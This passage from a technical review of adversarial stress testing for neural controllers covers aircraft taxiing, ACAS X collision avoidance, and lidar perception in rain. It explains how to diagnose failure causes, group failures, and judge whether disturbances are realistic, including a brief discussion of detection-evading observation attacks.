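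The unsafe states were concentrated near the edges of the runway. When the aircraft was close to an edge and facing away from the centreline, the camera recorded little of the runway, and the network's estimates were poor. More of the unsafe states were on the right side than on the left, because the camera is on the right wing and has a narrower view of the runway from there.

One group of failures had a less obvious cause. When the aircraft started 110 metres along the runway, to the right of the centreline, it steered towards a painted marking at the side and left the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal suspected that the network took the marking for the centreline. When they covered it with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft completed its run. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find this failure once.

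At 9 pm the aircraft was safe from the same starting state, which was surprising because cameras usually perform worse in the dark. The marking was hardly visible at night. To check whether this was the reason, the researchers blended the daytime marking into the night image at different strengths. The network's position error grew as the marking got brighter. This is stronger evidence than the patch alone, because only the marking changed. However, from a start near the left edge at 190 metres, the aircraft failed at night, when the centreline was too dim, but not in the morning.

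Chakraborty and Bansal also analysed a wheeled robot that navigates simulated offices by camera. It clipped table corners and chair legs, tried to pass through gaps too narrow for it, and drove into one wall and a glass door with the floor visible behind it. When they recoloured that wall to match another, the network steered the robot towards the free floor. The analysis used a grid of about 24 million states and took 6.5 days instead of an estimated 11,000.

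The failures in both taxiing studies involved the painted lines. Julian and colleagues' adversary hid lines, and in Chakraborty and Bansal's study the aircraft failed because of an extra line. The training data may explain part of this. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) found that a taxiing network was most accurate on the centreline, and attributed this to training images taken mainly from aircraft following it. The runways in the data also limit any list of known causes. The failure detector in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) was poor at predicting failures caused by yellow lines, because no runway in its training set had any.

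Some researchers replace the simulator with a learned model that generates an image for each state, so that a solver can cover all states in a region rather than only grid points. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses such a model, trained to be most accurate where the image affects the command. On four benchmarks, its computed sets of reachable states were 2 to 637 times smaller, and therefore more informative, than those of an earlier image generator. But the guarantee covers only the controller combined with the generated images, and how closely these match the real camera's images still has to be measured.

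### Patterns in the aircraft encounters

The tests of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X produced enough failures to compare with one another. Lee and colleagues sorted them by hand. In these simulations the sensors had no errors, and the adversary influenced how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. A pilot started to respond five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after any later one. Four patterns recurred in the 18 encounters between two aircraft that ended in a near mid-air collision:

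- The aircraft passed through each other's altitude during the five-second delay. A pilot told to climb while above the other aircraft was below it by the time the climb began, so the climb brought the two closer together.
- One aircraft turned or changed altitude unusually fast. ACAS X has to estimate the other aircraft's movement from its distance, angle and altitude, and a fast turn leaves less time to react.
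- During the delay, a pilot manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the instruction.
- Two aircraft were about to pass at a safe vertical distance when one suddenly accelerated towards the other's altitude.

Few of these failures had a single cause. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed altitudes during the delay while turning towards each other, and one had changed its vertical speed twice shortly before. Assigning this encounter to only one group would leave out part of the explanation.

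Knowing the cause of a failure doesn't always lead to a fix. ACAS X could guard against sudden manoeuvres by warning pilots earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary warnings. Lee and colleagues considered these manoeuvres extremely rare in practice, and the simulation left out the advance traffic alerts that make pilots less likely to attempt them.

In encounters between three aircraft, the search found a near mid-air collision in 25 of 100 cases and exposed a fault in the design. The systems coordinate in pairs by sending each other messages about which way not to go. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two stays level while they pass above and below it. In rare cases all three receive conflicting messages, so all three get the same instruction and none moves out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, but the search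 found it independently, which is some evidence that it can find real faults.

### Grouping failures automatically

Sorting by hand becomes impractical with hundreds of failures. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, grouped simulated encounters with a decision tree, which splits the data with one yes-or-no question after another. Each question is a logical rule about the whole run, such as "at some point, an instruction is active and the pilot is responding". A program generates candidate rules from a grammar and looks for the one with the lowest value of

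w₁ × impurity + w₂ × length of the rule,

where w₁ and w₂ are weights. For each of the two groups that a rule creates, the impurity is 2p(1 − p), with p the share of failures in the group, and the program adds the two values. Impurity is zero if each group contains only failures or only safe runs. The second term favours short rules that people can read.

The impurity formula, as the paper gives it, doesn't weight the groups by size, although decision trees usually do. It can therefore favor a rule that picks out very few failures. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs fail. A rule that picks out 25 runs, 18 of them failures, has an impurity of 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, where lower is better. A useless rule that puts 10 failures in each half scores 0.64. A rule that picks out just two failures and nothing else scores 0 + 0.30 = 0.30. The missing weighting may explain why one of the groups that Lee and colleagues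 obtained contained only two encounters.

Lee and colleagues used 10,000 encounters from the stress tests, including 863 near mid-air collisions, with 77 quantities recorded every second for 50 seconds. The tree sorted the encounters into 16 groups, six of which consisted mainly of near mid-air collisions. Lee and colleagues describe three of these six. In one, an aircraft accelerated towards the other about five seconds before the near collision. In another, the aircraft crossed altitudes early without an instruction and then turned back towards each other. In the third, they crossed altitudes during the pilot's delay. The first and third groups match patterns from the manual sorting.

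The trees classified 95.9 per cent of new encounters correctly, but calling every encounter safe would be correct in 91.4 per cent of cases. Average recall over the two classes is more informative, because calling every encounter safe would score only 0.5. The trees scored 0.91. Their rules describe how failures differ from safe runs, but an engineer still has to find out which differences cause the failures.

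Other methods group failures by similarity. *Dynasto* turns each driving failure into a chronological list of events. The distance between two failures is the number of events that have to be added, removed or replaced to turn one list into the other. A standard clustering algorithm then groups nearby failures into types such as late braking or collisions while changing lanes. The method still needs some manual work, because the researchers used about 100 labelled scenarios to choose one of its settings.

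*Zetta ζ* (2026) groups failed robot runs by when they first diverge from successful ones, then examines the most typical run in each group. *F4R* (2026) similarly records the first frame where the failure is visible, the operation that went wrong and up to three likely factors, such as lighting or friction. The first divergence can be misleading when an adversary plans ahead. In the taxiing failure, the first divergence would be the swing to the right, but the rudder command was most vulnerable later, in the gap between the dashes.

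Models that interpret images and text can also write the explanations. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) gave such a model selected frames from before and after each failure and asked for the likely cause. A second language model grouped the explanations several times, using differently worded instructions, and merged the results. For a robot's collisions in simulated offices, the method identified glass doors, featureless walls and protruding corners as likely causes, which Chakraborty and Bansal had previously identified by hand.

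For 100 simulated failures of a kitchen robot, the groups covered all eight causes that experts had listed. The individual explanations were less reliable, agreeing with the experts' explanations in 76 per cent of the simulated cases and 57 per cent of 30 cases with a real robot. A language model scored the agreement. Gupta and colleagues warn that explanations can be plausible but wrong. A group built on such explanations can look convincing because its members share the same mistake.

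The number of groups isn't a finding about the controller either. *DISEIL* (2026) found three groups of failures in a robot block-pushing task, but cautions that three is not the number of ways to fail. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which studies software agents, uses a stricter check. It accepts a group's description only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it, and then tests the description on failures that weren't used to form the groups.

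### A procedure for finding the cause

Taken together, these studies suggest five steps for a neural controller under observation perturbations.

1. Collect failures from many starting states, solvers and random seeds, with the disturbances and images for every step. Keep safe runs from similar starts as well, because a feature that appears in every failure may appear in every safe run too.
2. Group the failures by what happened before them, and look at several from each group. A single search tends to return many versions of one failure, so the size of a group says little about how often that failure would occur in use.
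3. Form a hypothesis that predicts something new, such as "the aircraft will stay on the taxiway if the centreline has no gaps".
4. Intervene by changing only the suspected cause. As a control, make a change of similar size that should have no effect, for instance by covering a plain piece of runway instead of the marking.
5. Retest, first with the old failure and then with a fresh search.

Replaying a failure sequence shows whether the change prevents that particular failure. In the replay, the tester should keep the size and direction of each push but recompute the pixel changes, since those tuned to the old scene may stop working simply because the scene is different. A new search shows whether the adversary can cause a failure in some other way.

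Testers can also intervene inside the network. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use a second network to split a controller's internal activity into separate features, and link each one to the robot's position, movement or surroundings. They raise or lower a feature to see how the robot's actions change. This can show that a feature influences those actions, but the tester still has to find out what in the image activates the feature.

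Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, took TaxiNet, an experimental system made by Boeing, through a complete cycle of analysis and redesign. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, rather than altering pixels directly. Boeing didn't tell them which images it had used for training, so they couldn't guess the weak points in advance. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It did so in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

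With so few conditions, simple plots were enough to group the failures. The aircraft did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim, and at an intersection about 1,450 metres along the runway, where the markings were obscured. It also did badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, although it did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and was much fainter under clouds. They reran the simulations at different times of day with shadows switched off, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This test is more convincing than a replay from other starting points because only the shadows changed.

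To find which part of the system was at fault, the researchers also gave the steering rule the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement in every case that had failed before. The network's errors were therefore necessary for these failures, although a more cautious steering rule might have tolerated some of them.

Retraining showed how hard it is to fix the controller even after diagnosing its failures. The first three new networks in the table learned from new sets of images, each as large as the original set. The last three started from the network trained on random conditions and learned from that network's images plus 20 per cent more.

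| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, more from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random set plus more random images | 85% | – |
| Random set plus images from a learned distribution of failures | 82% | – |
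| Random set plus images of the intersection | 73% | – |

More varied images removed the dependence on time of day and clouds but did not fix the problem at the intersection. Adding only images of the intersection made the controller worse overall than adding none. Targeted data worked better for the office robot of Gupta and colleagues. Adding 40,000 samples from places that resembled its known failures reduced the failure rate from 46 to 18 per cent, while adding the same number of samples spread evenly reduced it to 34 per cent.

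The best of Fremont and colleagues' networks still strayed several metres from the centreline at the intersection, and it did worse than the other two new sets along the rest of the runway. A retest limited to the intersection would have shown only the improvement.

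## Weak controller or unrealistic disturbance

A failure sequence may justify months of retraining, or it may depend on disturbances that the controller will never encounter. We can't tell which is true from the likelihood score of an adaptive stress test alone, because the score depends on a disturbance model that the tester chose. Most of the useful tests need few resources and involve rerunning the same simulator with one thing changed.

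### "Most likely" does not mean likely

The most likely failure can still be very improbable, because it only has to be more likely than the other failures under the chosen disturbance model. Lee and colleagues found 28 runs in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and judged all of them operationally rare. The three they describe in detail have densities of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹, 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2.7 × 10⁻⁴.

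These densities are not accident probabilities, and a low density doesn't make a run unusual. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple test in which a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser beams) observes a nearby car. Each lidar point on the car goes missing with a probability of 0.1. The adversary removed 15 points from the front of the car at one step. The perception software then got the car's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees and predicted that the car would drive the opposite way.

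If the car had 150 points, the single most likely outcome would be losing none, but this would happen only once in about 7 million scans. A typical scan would lose about 15 points, although any particular choice of 15 is about 200 trillion times less probable than losing none. Losing 15 points is therefore ordinary, so a tester needs to know how many of the possible choices reverse the heading. The tester should also compare a failure's score with those of ordinary disturbed runs, because an undisturbed run may be as rare as the failure.

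The failure labeled "most likely" also depends on the solver. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found higher-probability failures for a simulated autonomous car than Monte Carlo tree search did.

The score may also leave out how likely the starting situation is. In one of the ACAS X failures, the aircraft start out flying away from each other while turning towards each other. The density covers only the manoeuvres after the start, and Lee and colleagues could not tell how two aircraft would get into that situation.

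### Rescoring the taxiing failures

In the taxiing study, Julian and colleagues gave each disturbance a normal density with mean zero and standard deviation σ, but didn't report the value of σ. Their scores for the searches with two choices all fit

−0.919 − (δ/0.01)²/2 per step,

which implies σ = 0.01. The last two columns below are recalculations from this formula and do not appear in their paper.

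| δ | Steps | Published score | Score in raw pixel units | Score relative to no disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 | −6.1 | −101.9 |
| 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 | −12.5 | −100.9 |
| 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 | −51.2 | −128.6 |
| 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 | −47.5 | −88.0 |

Only the relative scores in the last column are independent of the unit. Their ranking is also the same for any σ, because changing σ multiplies them all by the same factor.

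The probability of the failures depends on σ, and even more on whether errors persist. The 11-step failure consists of 11 pushes to the left of four standard deviations each, for a total of 44. Suppose, as a simplification, that the aircraft leaves the taxiway whenever 11 pushes add up to at least that total. The probability of failure is then as follows.

| Assumption about the pushes | Distance to failure, in standard deviations of the total | Probability of failure |
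|---|---|---|
| Independent, σ = 0.01 | 13.3 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Independent, σ = 0.02 | 6.6 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| σ = 0.01, correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next | 4.8 | one in a million |
| σ = 0.01, the same push at every step | 4.0 | one in 31,600 |

Ignoring the failure would be justified if the first figure were right, but not if the last were. The study reports no measurement of σ or the correlation, so we can't tell from its scores which figure is closer to the truth.

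Persistence makes some failures more likely, but not all. With a correlation of 0.9, the relative score of the 11-step failure rises from −88 to −12.2. In the 21-step failure, the disturbance pushes the aircraft right and then left. If it reverses direction only once, the score stays at −128.6, because the sudden reversal lowers the score as much as persistence raises it.

### A small change in exactly the wrong direction

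The disturbance model in the taxiing study scores the size of the largest pixel change and ignores the pattern. The solver, however, picks the pattern that moves the rudder command furthest. Suppose that the command responds linearly and that all 128 pixels have the same influence w, apart from the sign. At δ = 0.035, the worst pattern shifts the command by

128 × 0.035 × w = 4.48w.

If each pixel instead has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the command is

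√128 × 0.01 × w = 0.113w.

The worst pattern therefore shifts the command by about 40 times the standard deviation that ordinary pixel noise causes in it, but counts as only 3.5 standard deviations in the disturbance model. Independent noise would practically never produce such a shift. The gap is smaller if a few pixels have most of the influence. If only 16 pixels affect the command, all equally, the shift is 14 standard deviations, and if only one does, it is 3.5. A tester can calculate the shift in standard deviations for a real image by dividing the sum of the absolute gradient entries by the square root of the sum of their squares, then multiplying by δ/σ.

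The failure still can't be dismissed, because many real causes change pixels together. Worn paint dims a whole line at once, and the reconstructed images in the taxiing study had darkened edge lines. If some cause always produced the worst pattern and only its strength varied, with a standard deviation of 0.01, 3.5 would be the right figure.

Real causes lie between these extremes. Suppose a shadow changes every pixel by 0.035, with 60 per cent of the pixels changing in the harmful direction and 40 per cent in the opposite direction. The net shift is a fifth of the worst case, which is still about eight standard deviations of independent noise. Julian and colleagues mention skid marks, reflective puddles and paint spots as things a taxiing aircraft would encounter, but they didn't test them.

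Brightening every pixel by the same amount cannot cause the disturbance, because the program sets the average of each picture to 0.5. Electronic noise in the camera is also an unlikely cause, because each of the 128 values is an average over 16 pixels, which reduces independent noise to a quarter or less. For σ to be 0.01 after averaging, the noise in the larger picture would have to be at least about 0.04, or ten of the 255 brightness levels.

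### Natural disturbances and deliberate attacks

The probability of a disturbance matters when it comes from rain, wear or sensor noise. An attacker chooses the disturbance, so the relevant questions are whether the attacker can produce it and whether anyone would notice it in time.

To carry out the taxiing attack exactly as the solver computed it, an attacker would need to alter the images between the camera and the network, with a new pattern every second. Someone with that access could replace the image, so keeping δ small would only help avoid detection. An attacker without that access could paint over a marking or put an object beside the taxiway. The same change would have to mislead the network from every position along the aircraft's path, which is a much tighter restriction than δ.

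A detector can examine the whole series of observations, even if each one looks normal by itself. For example, a reported position may jump backwards while the vehicle is moving forwards. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, measure how detectable an attack is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL = Σ P(h) × log[P(h)/Q(h)],

where h is a history of observations and actions, P(h) is its probability without the attack and Q(h) its probability with it. If the divergence is zero, the two kinds of history are equally common, and no detector can do better than guessing.

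Their example has two possible starting states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The controller observes the state and makes one choice, which earns an average return of 1 without an attack. An adversary that always reports the wrong state reduces the return to 0, but it also makes the controller observe the first state in two-thirds of runs instead of one-third. The divergence is 0.23 per run, so a detector that knows both sets of probabilities needs about 30 runs on average to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that an attack is under way.

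The undetectable attack always misreports the first state but misreports the second only half the time. The controller then observes the second state with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, as it would without the attack. The average return under this attack is 1/6, so the attacker does less damage than it could in order to remain hidden.

For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues train an adversary to minimise the controller's return while keeping the divergence below a limit. The training program raises a penalty when the divergence exceeds the limit and lowers the penalty when the divergence is below it. Unlike the best adversary in an ordinary SA-MDP, this adversary needs to remember what the controller has observed and done, because the detector uses the same history.

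In the experiments, these attacks were much harder to detect automatically than earlier ones, and a small study with human participants suggested the same for people. The attacks exploit randomness in the environment. If a system's starting state and movements were fully predictable, any false observation would reveal the attack. The size of a disturbance is a poor guide to whether it can be detected, since an undetectable attack may report a completely different state.

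A tester can run the recorded failure through whatever monitoring the vehicle has and note when the alarm goes off. Timing matters as much as accuracy, because a detector that needs evidence from 30 runs can't help if the aircraft leaves the taxiway after 11 seconds.

### Running the controller without a disturbance

Replaying a run with every disturbance set to zero takes one simulation. If the controller still fails, observation errors are not the cause.

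The ACAS Xu networks show why this check matters. The exact search found that observation errors of less than 1 per cent of the input range can lead these networks into a near mid-air collision. But Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found near mid-air collisions from other starting states without any sensor error, assuming that the aircraft follows every instruction immediately and that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed. An earlier study simulated 1.5 million encounters with errors in sensing and control and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 10⁻⁴, but it could not separate failures caused by those errors from failures caused by the networks.

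Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, then looked for states one second earlier in which the networks would have given the instruction that led to the collision. They repeated this until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. Rounding changes what the networks receive, so they replayed each failure on the original system. The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute.

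In one failure, a fast aircraft comes into range and the slower one is immediately told to turn, but they still collide. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range might prevent this. Another failure is stronger evidence of a weak controller, because one aircraft is already moving out of the other's path when the networks turn it back. Without the networks' advice, the two would not have collided.

In a third failure, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the other aircraft's bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

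Random simulation would probably have missed most of these cases. In 1.5 million runs without noise, an average of 17 failed when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 failed when they were still converging in altitude. Bak and Tran drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole operating range, so these are not accident rates for real traffic. Almost all the random failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft under test flew at 1,000 feet per second or more. The original system failed in one case at 964 feet per second.

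### Random noise and a range of bounds

The next comparison is between the adversary's disturbances and random ones of the same size. For a fair comparison, every pixel in the random pattern should change by the full δ, with a random sign. With 128 equally influential pixels, such a pattern typically moves the command about an eleventh as far as the worst pattern does. In the taxiing study, the solver's patterns caused failures at a bound of 0.035, but random patterns did not.

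If random noise also makes the controller fail, the weakness is broad and will probably matter in ordinary use. If only the adversary can make it fail, the failure depends on particular patterns, and the tester has to find out whether those patterns could occur in practice.

Repeating both tests at several values of δ shows how close the controller is to failure. The tester plots the share of starting states that lead to a failure against δ, with one curve for random noise and one for the adversary, and marks the largest error recorded from the real sensor. Failures that begin well below this mark deserve attention even if random noise causes none. Failures that begin at three times the largest recorded error may matter, but only if the recordings missed some condition that the controller will meet. For small controllers, an exact search can certify the minimum noise that causes a failure,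 and the tester can use that value instead of the smallest δ at which the adversary succeeds.

The taxiing study gives only a rough version of this plot because it ran its tree searches from a single starting point and has no recorded sensor errors to compare with δ.

### Disturbances that weather can produce

A physical model can restrict the adversary to disturbances that might occur. In their main experiment, Delecki and colleagues used a model of how raindrops affect lidar. Rain can remove points, make distances less accurate or create false points where a beam reflects off a drop. The adversary worked with three rain rates and a random seed that determined the details, so it could not place individual points freely.

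Delecki and colleagues tested software that detects vehicles, tracks them and predicts their paths. They used 123 recorded driving scenes, each 20 seconds long and in clear weather. A tracking failure meant losing a vehicle or misjudging its position by more than 2 metres. A prediction failure meant that all five of the most confident predictions ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. They didn't count failures that also occurred without rain. The table shows the share of scenes in which each method found a failure.

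| Rain rate | Failures counted | Random rain | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 mm per hour | tracking and prediction | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| 20 to 40 mm per hour | tracking and prediction | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| 5 to 15 mm per hour | prediction only | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Random rain caused failures in more than a fifth of the scenes, so the software can fail even when the disturbance isn't chosen to make it fail. In heavy rain, the search found failures in about twice as many scenes as random rain did. An older attack found failures in 69.1 per cent of scenes, the highest figure, but it removes the lidar points that matter most to the detector, and rain doesn't remove points on that basis.

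Disturbances that are each physically possible can still form an impossible sequence. The likelihood score in this study treats successive disturbances as independent. This may be reasonable for the drops that individual beams hit, but the intensity of rain hardly changes between two scans a twentieth of a second apart. A tester should therefore check whether the rain in a failure sequence changes faster than real rain could.

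The scenes were also recordings, so the car could not react to the software's mistakes. The failures were errors in estimated positions and paths, and a tester would need a closed-loop simulation to find out which lead to a collision.

### Fitting the disturbance model to recorded errors

The best way to choose σ and the correlation over time is to measure them. The tester records the true state and the controller's estimate of it in many real runs, subtracts one from the other, and fits a model to the differences. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds such an error model for systems that estimate their state from images, derives a safety guarantee from it, and then validates the guarantee for the environment where the system will operate. This validation is necessary because errors measured on one runway in summer may not represent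 those on another in winter.

The number of separate runs matters as well as the number of measurements. Suppose a camera's error has a part that is fixed within each run, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across runs, and independent jitter at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.01. In a thousand images from a single run, the error would have a standard deviation of only about 0.01. Pooling many runs would give the correct total of about 0.032, but the disturbance model would still have to include the correlation between steps.

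*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) reports this problem on real hardware. It fitted a disturbance set to 261 samples from three runs and tested it on another run. For targets of 90, 95 and 99 per cent, the predicted regions contained 96.4, 98.2 and 98.2 per cent of the new measurements. An estimate from only one run was too optimistic and did not generalise to new data.

The paper counts all three targets as met, but 98.2 per cent is slightly short of 99. The percentages match 54 and 55 hits out of 56, and a single miss in 56 is consistent with a true rate of 99 per cent. A sample this small can't confirm that a disturbance model is accurate for rare disturbances, where failures usually occur. The fitted set also includes errors in the model of the machine's motion, so a tester could not use it directly as a model of observation errors.

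A camera often has no "true image" to subtract from the recorded one. The tester can instead model the error in the estimated position, or photograph worn markings, shadows and wet surfaces and measure how much each changes the controller's command. The network's gradient shows which of these image changes resemble the adversary's pattern.

### Asking people who know the system

Domain experts can rule out inputs that a mathematical bound allows. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) looked for wrong advice in one of the ACAS Xu networks. They grouped about 2.7 million inputs with known correct advice into clusters, so that all the inputs in a cluster had the same correct advice. A verification solver then searched the 40 densest clusters for inputs for which the network gave different advice, and found some in six.

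The developers of the networks added the condition that the other aircraft's heading and the speeds of both aircraft match those of nearby inputs that the network handled correctly, so only the distance and the bearing could vary. Gopinath and colleagues repeated the search under this condition for two selected combinations of heading and speeds in each cluster. In two of the six clusters, the solver now proved that the network always gave the right advice. In the other four, it still found wrong advice, such as a strong left turn instead of a strong right one.

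The experts accepted these four cases as valid but considered them borderline and of little importance. A tester should ask separately whether an input can occur and whether the wrong output matters. But the experts were judging single pieces of advice. Bak and Tran later followed the advice of the same family of networks over whole encounters and found collisions, so experts should review the complete sequence and its outcome before they dismiss a failure.

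### A baseline system under the same disturbances

If another system copes with the same disturbances, the failure was avoidable. Differential stress testing, which ran ACAS X and TCAS on the same random seeds, searches directly for such cases. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, reports that each of the 2,700 encounters took three hours on one processor, twice as long as an ordinary search, for a total of about 8,100 processor hours.

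They kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each encounter, since several may contain useful failures. They also penalised runs in which a pilot accelerated hard against the system's advice, because the developers already knew about that kind of failure. The penalty leaves more of the search for unfamiliar failures, but the results no longer show how common the known one is.

Of the 27,000 runs, 28 ended with a near mid-air collision under ACAS X. In one of them, each aircraft was approaching the other's altitude at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they crossed before the pilots could respond, and its next instruction brought them closer together. Under TCAS, which gave no instruction, the aircraft did not collide.

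In two other examples, TCAS prevented the collision by warning the pilots earlier. ACAS X waits longer so that it issues fewer unnecessary warnings, but this delay can be harmful when aircraft climb or descend quickly. These failures therefore result from a deliberate tradeoff in its design. The reverse search found 39 runs in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. In one that Lee and colleagues describe, TCAS reversed its instructions after the aircraft had crossed altitudes. The pilots' delay then led to two more crossings, the last of which ended in a near mid-air collision.

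For a neural controller, the baseline can be an earlier version, a simple rule-based controller or the same steering rule given the true position. If a solver generates the pixel patterns, the tester must recompute them for each network, because a pattern designed for one network may have little effect on another, which would make the baseline look better than it is. Searching in both directions helps to avoid this bias.

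If the baseline fails too, the disturbance may be too severe for any controller, or the two systems may share a weakness, for example from training on the same images. If a controller that receives the true state also fails from the same start, better perception alone would not have prevented the accident.

### Estimating how often the controller would fail

The tester can estimate a failure rate by random simulation, given a disturbance model based on measurements, but not from a single failure sequence. About 300,000 runs without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in 100,000 fails. For rarer failures, the tester can use the linear formula if the system has gradients, or a sampler that draws many failures, such as the diffusion model of Wang and colleagues.

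The estimate is only as accurate as the model of the situations and disturbances. Before ACAS X became a standard, researchers compared it with TCAS on three large sets of simulated encounters. Lee and colleagues report the share of encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision.

| Number of encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,956,128 | 0.022% | 0.017% | 20% |
| 75,173,906 | 0.044% | 0.036% | 17% |
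| 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |

ACAS X failed about 100 times as often in the last set as in the first, but it was safer than TCAS in all three. A comparison between two systems can therefore be more reliable than either system's absolute failure rate. A tester who needs the absolute rate should repeat the estimate for every σ and correlation consistent with the recorded errors, and report the range.

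The acceptable failure rate depends on how often people will use the controller. If aircraft fitted with it made 10,000 taxi runs a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per run would occur about once every 100 days.

### From test results to a verdict

No single test is enough to tell a weak controller from an unrealistic disturbance. Even when a failure needs a very precise pixel pattern, it may indicate that a worn line would cause the same failure, as the taxiing study suggests. The table gives the most reasonable conclusion for common combinations of results.

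| Pattern of results | Verdict | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The controller fails from the same start without any disturbance | Weak controller, or a situation that no controller could handle | Compare it with a baseline, then repair the controller or restrict where it operates |
| Random noise at the measured level causes failures | Weak controller in ordinary use | Repair it before deployment |
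| Only the adversary causes failures, but worn markings, rain or another real cause has the same effect | Weak controller under conditions that it may meet | Repair it, and estimate how often those conditions occur |
| Only precise pixel patterns cause failures, and no known physical cause has a similar effect | Sensitive network, but an unrealistic failure sequence | Search again with physically possible disturbances |
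| The failure requires access to the camera's data | Security weakness, whatever its natural probability | Protect the data, and test whether monitoring detects the attack in time |
| The failure begins only far above the measured errors, and a good baseline also fails | Unrealistic or excessive disturbance | Lower δ, and keep the case in case conditions change |
| The disturbances are plausible one at a time but change faster than the real cause could | Unrealistic sequence | Add correlation over time to the disturbance model and search again |
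| The starting state is one that the system may be unable to reach | No verdict yet | Look for a realistic path to that state |
| The ranking or the failure rate changes greatly with σ or the correlation | No verdict yet | Measure the errors in more runs |
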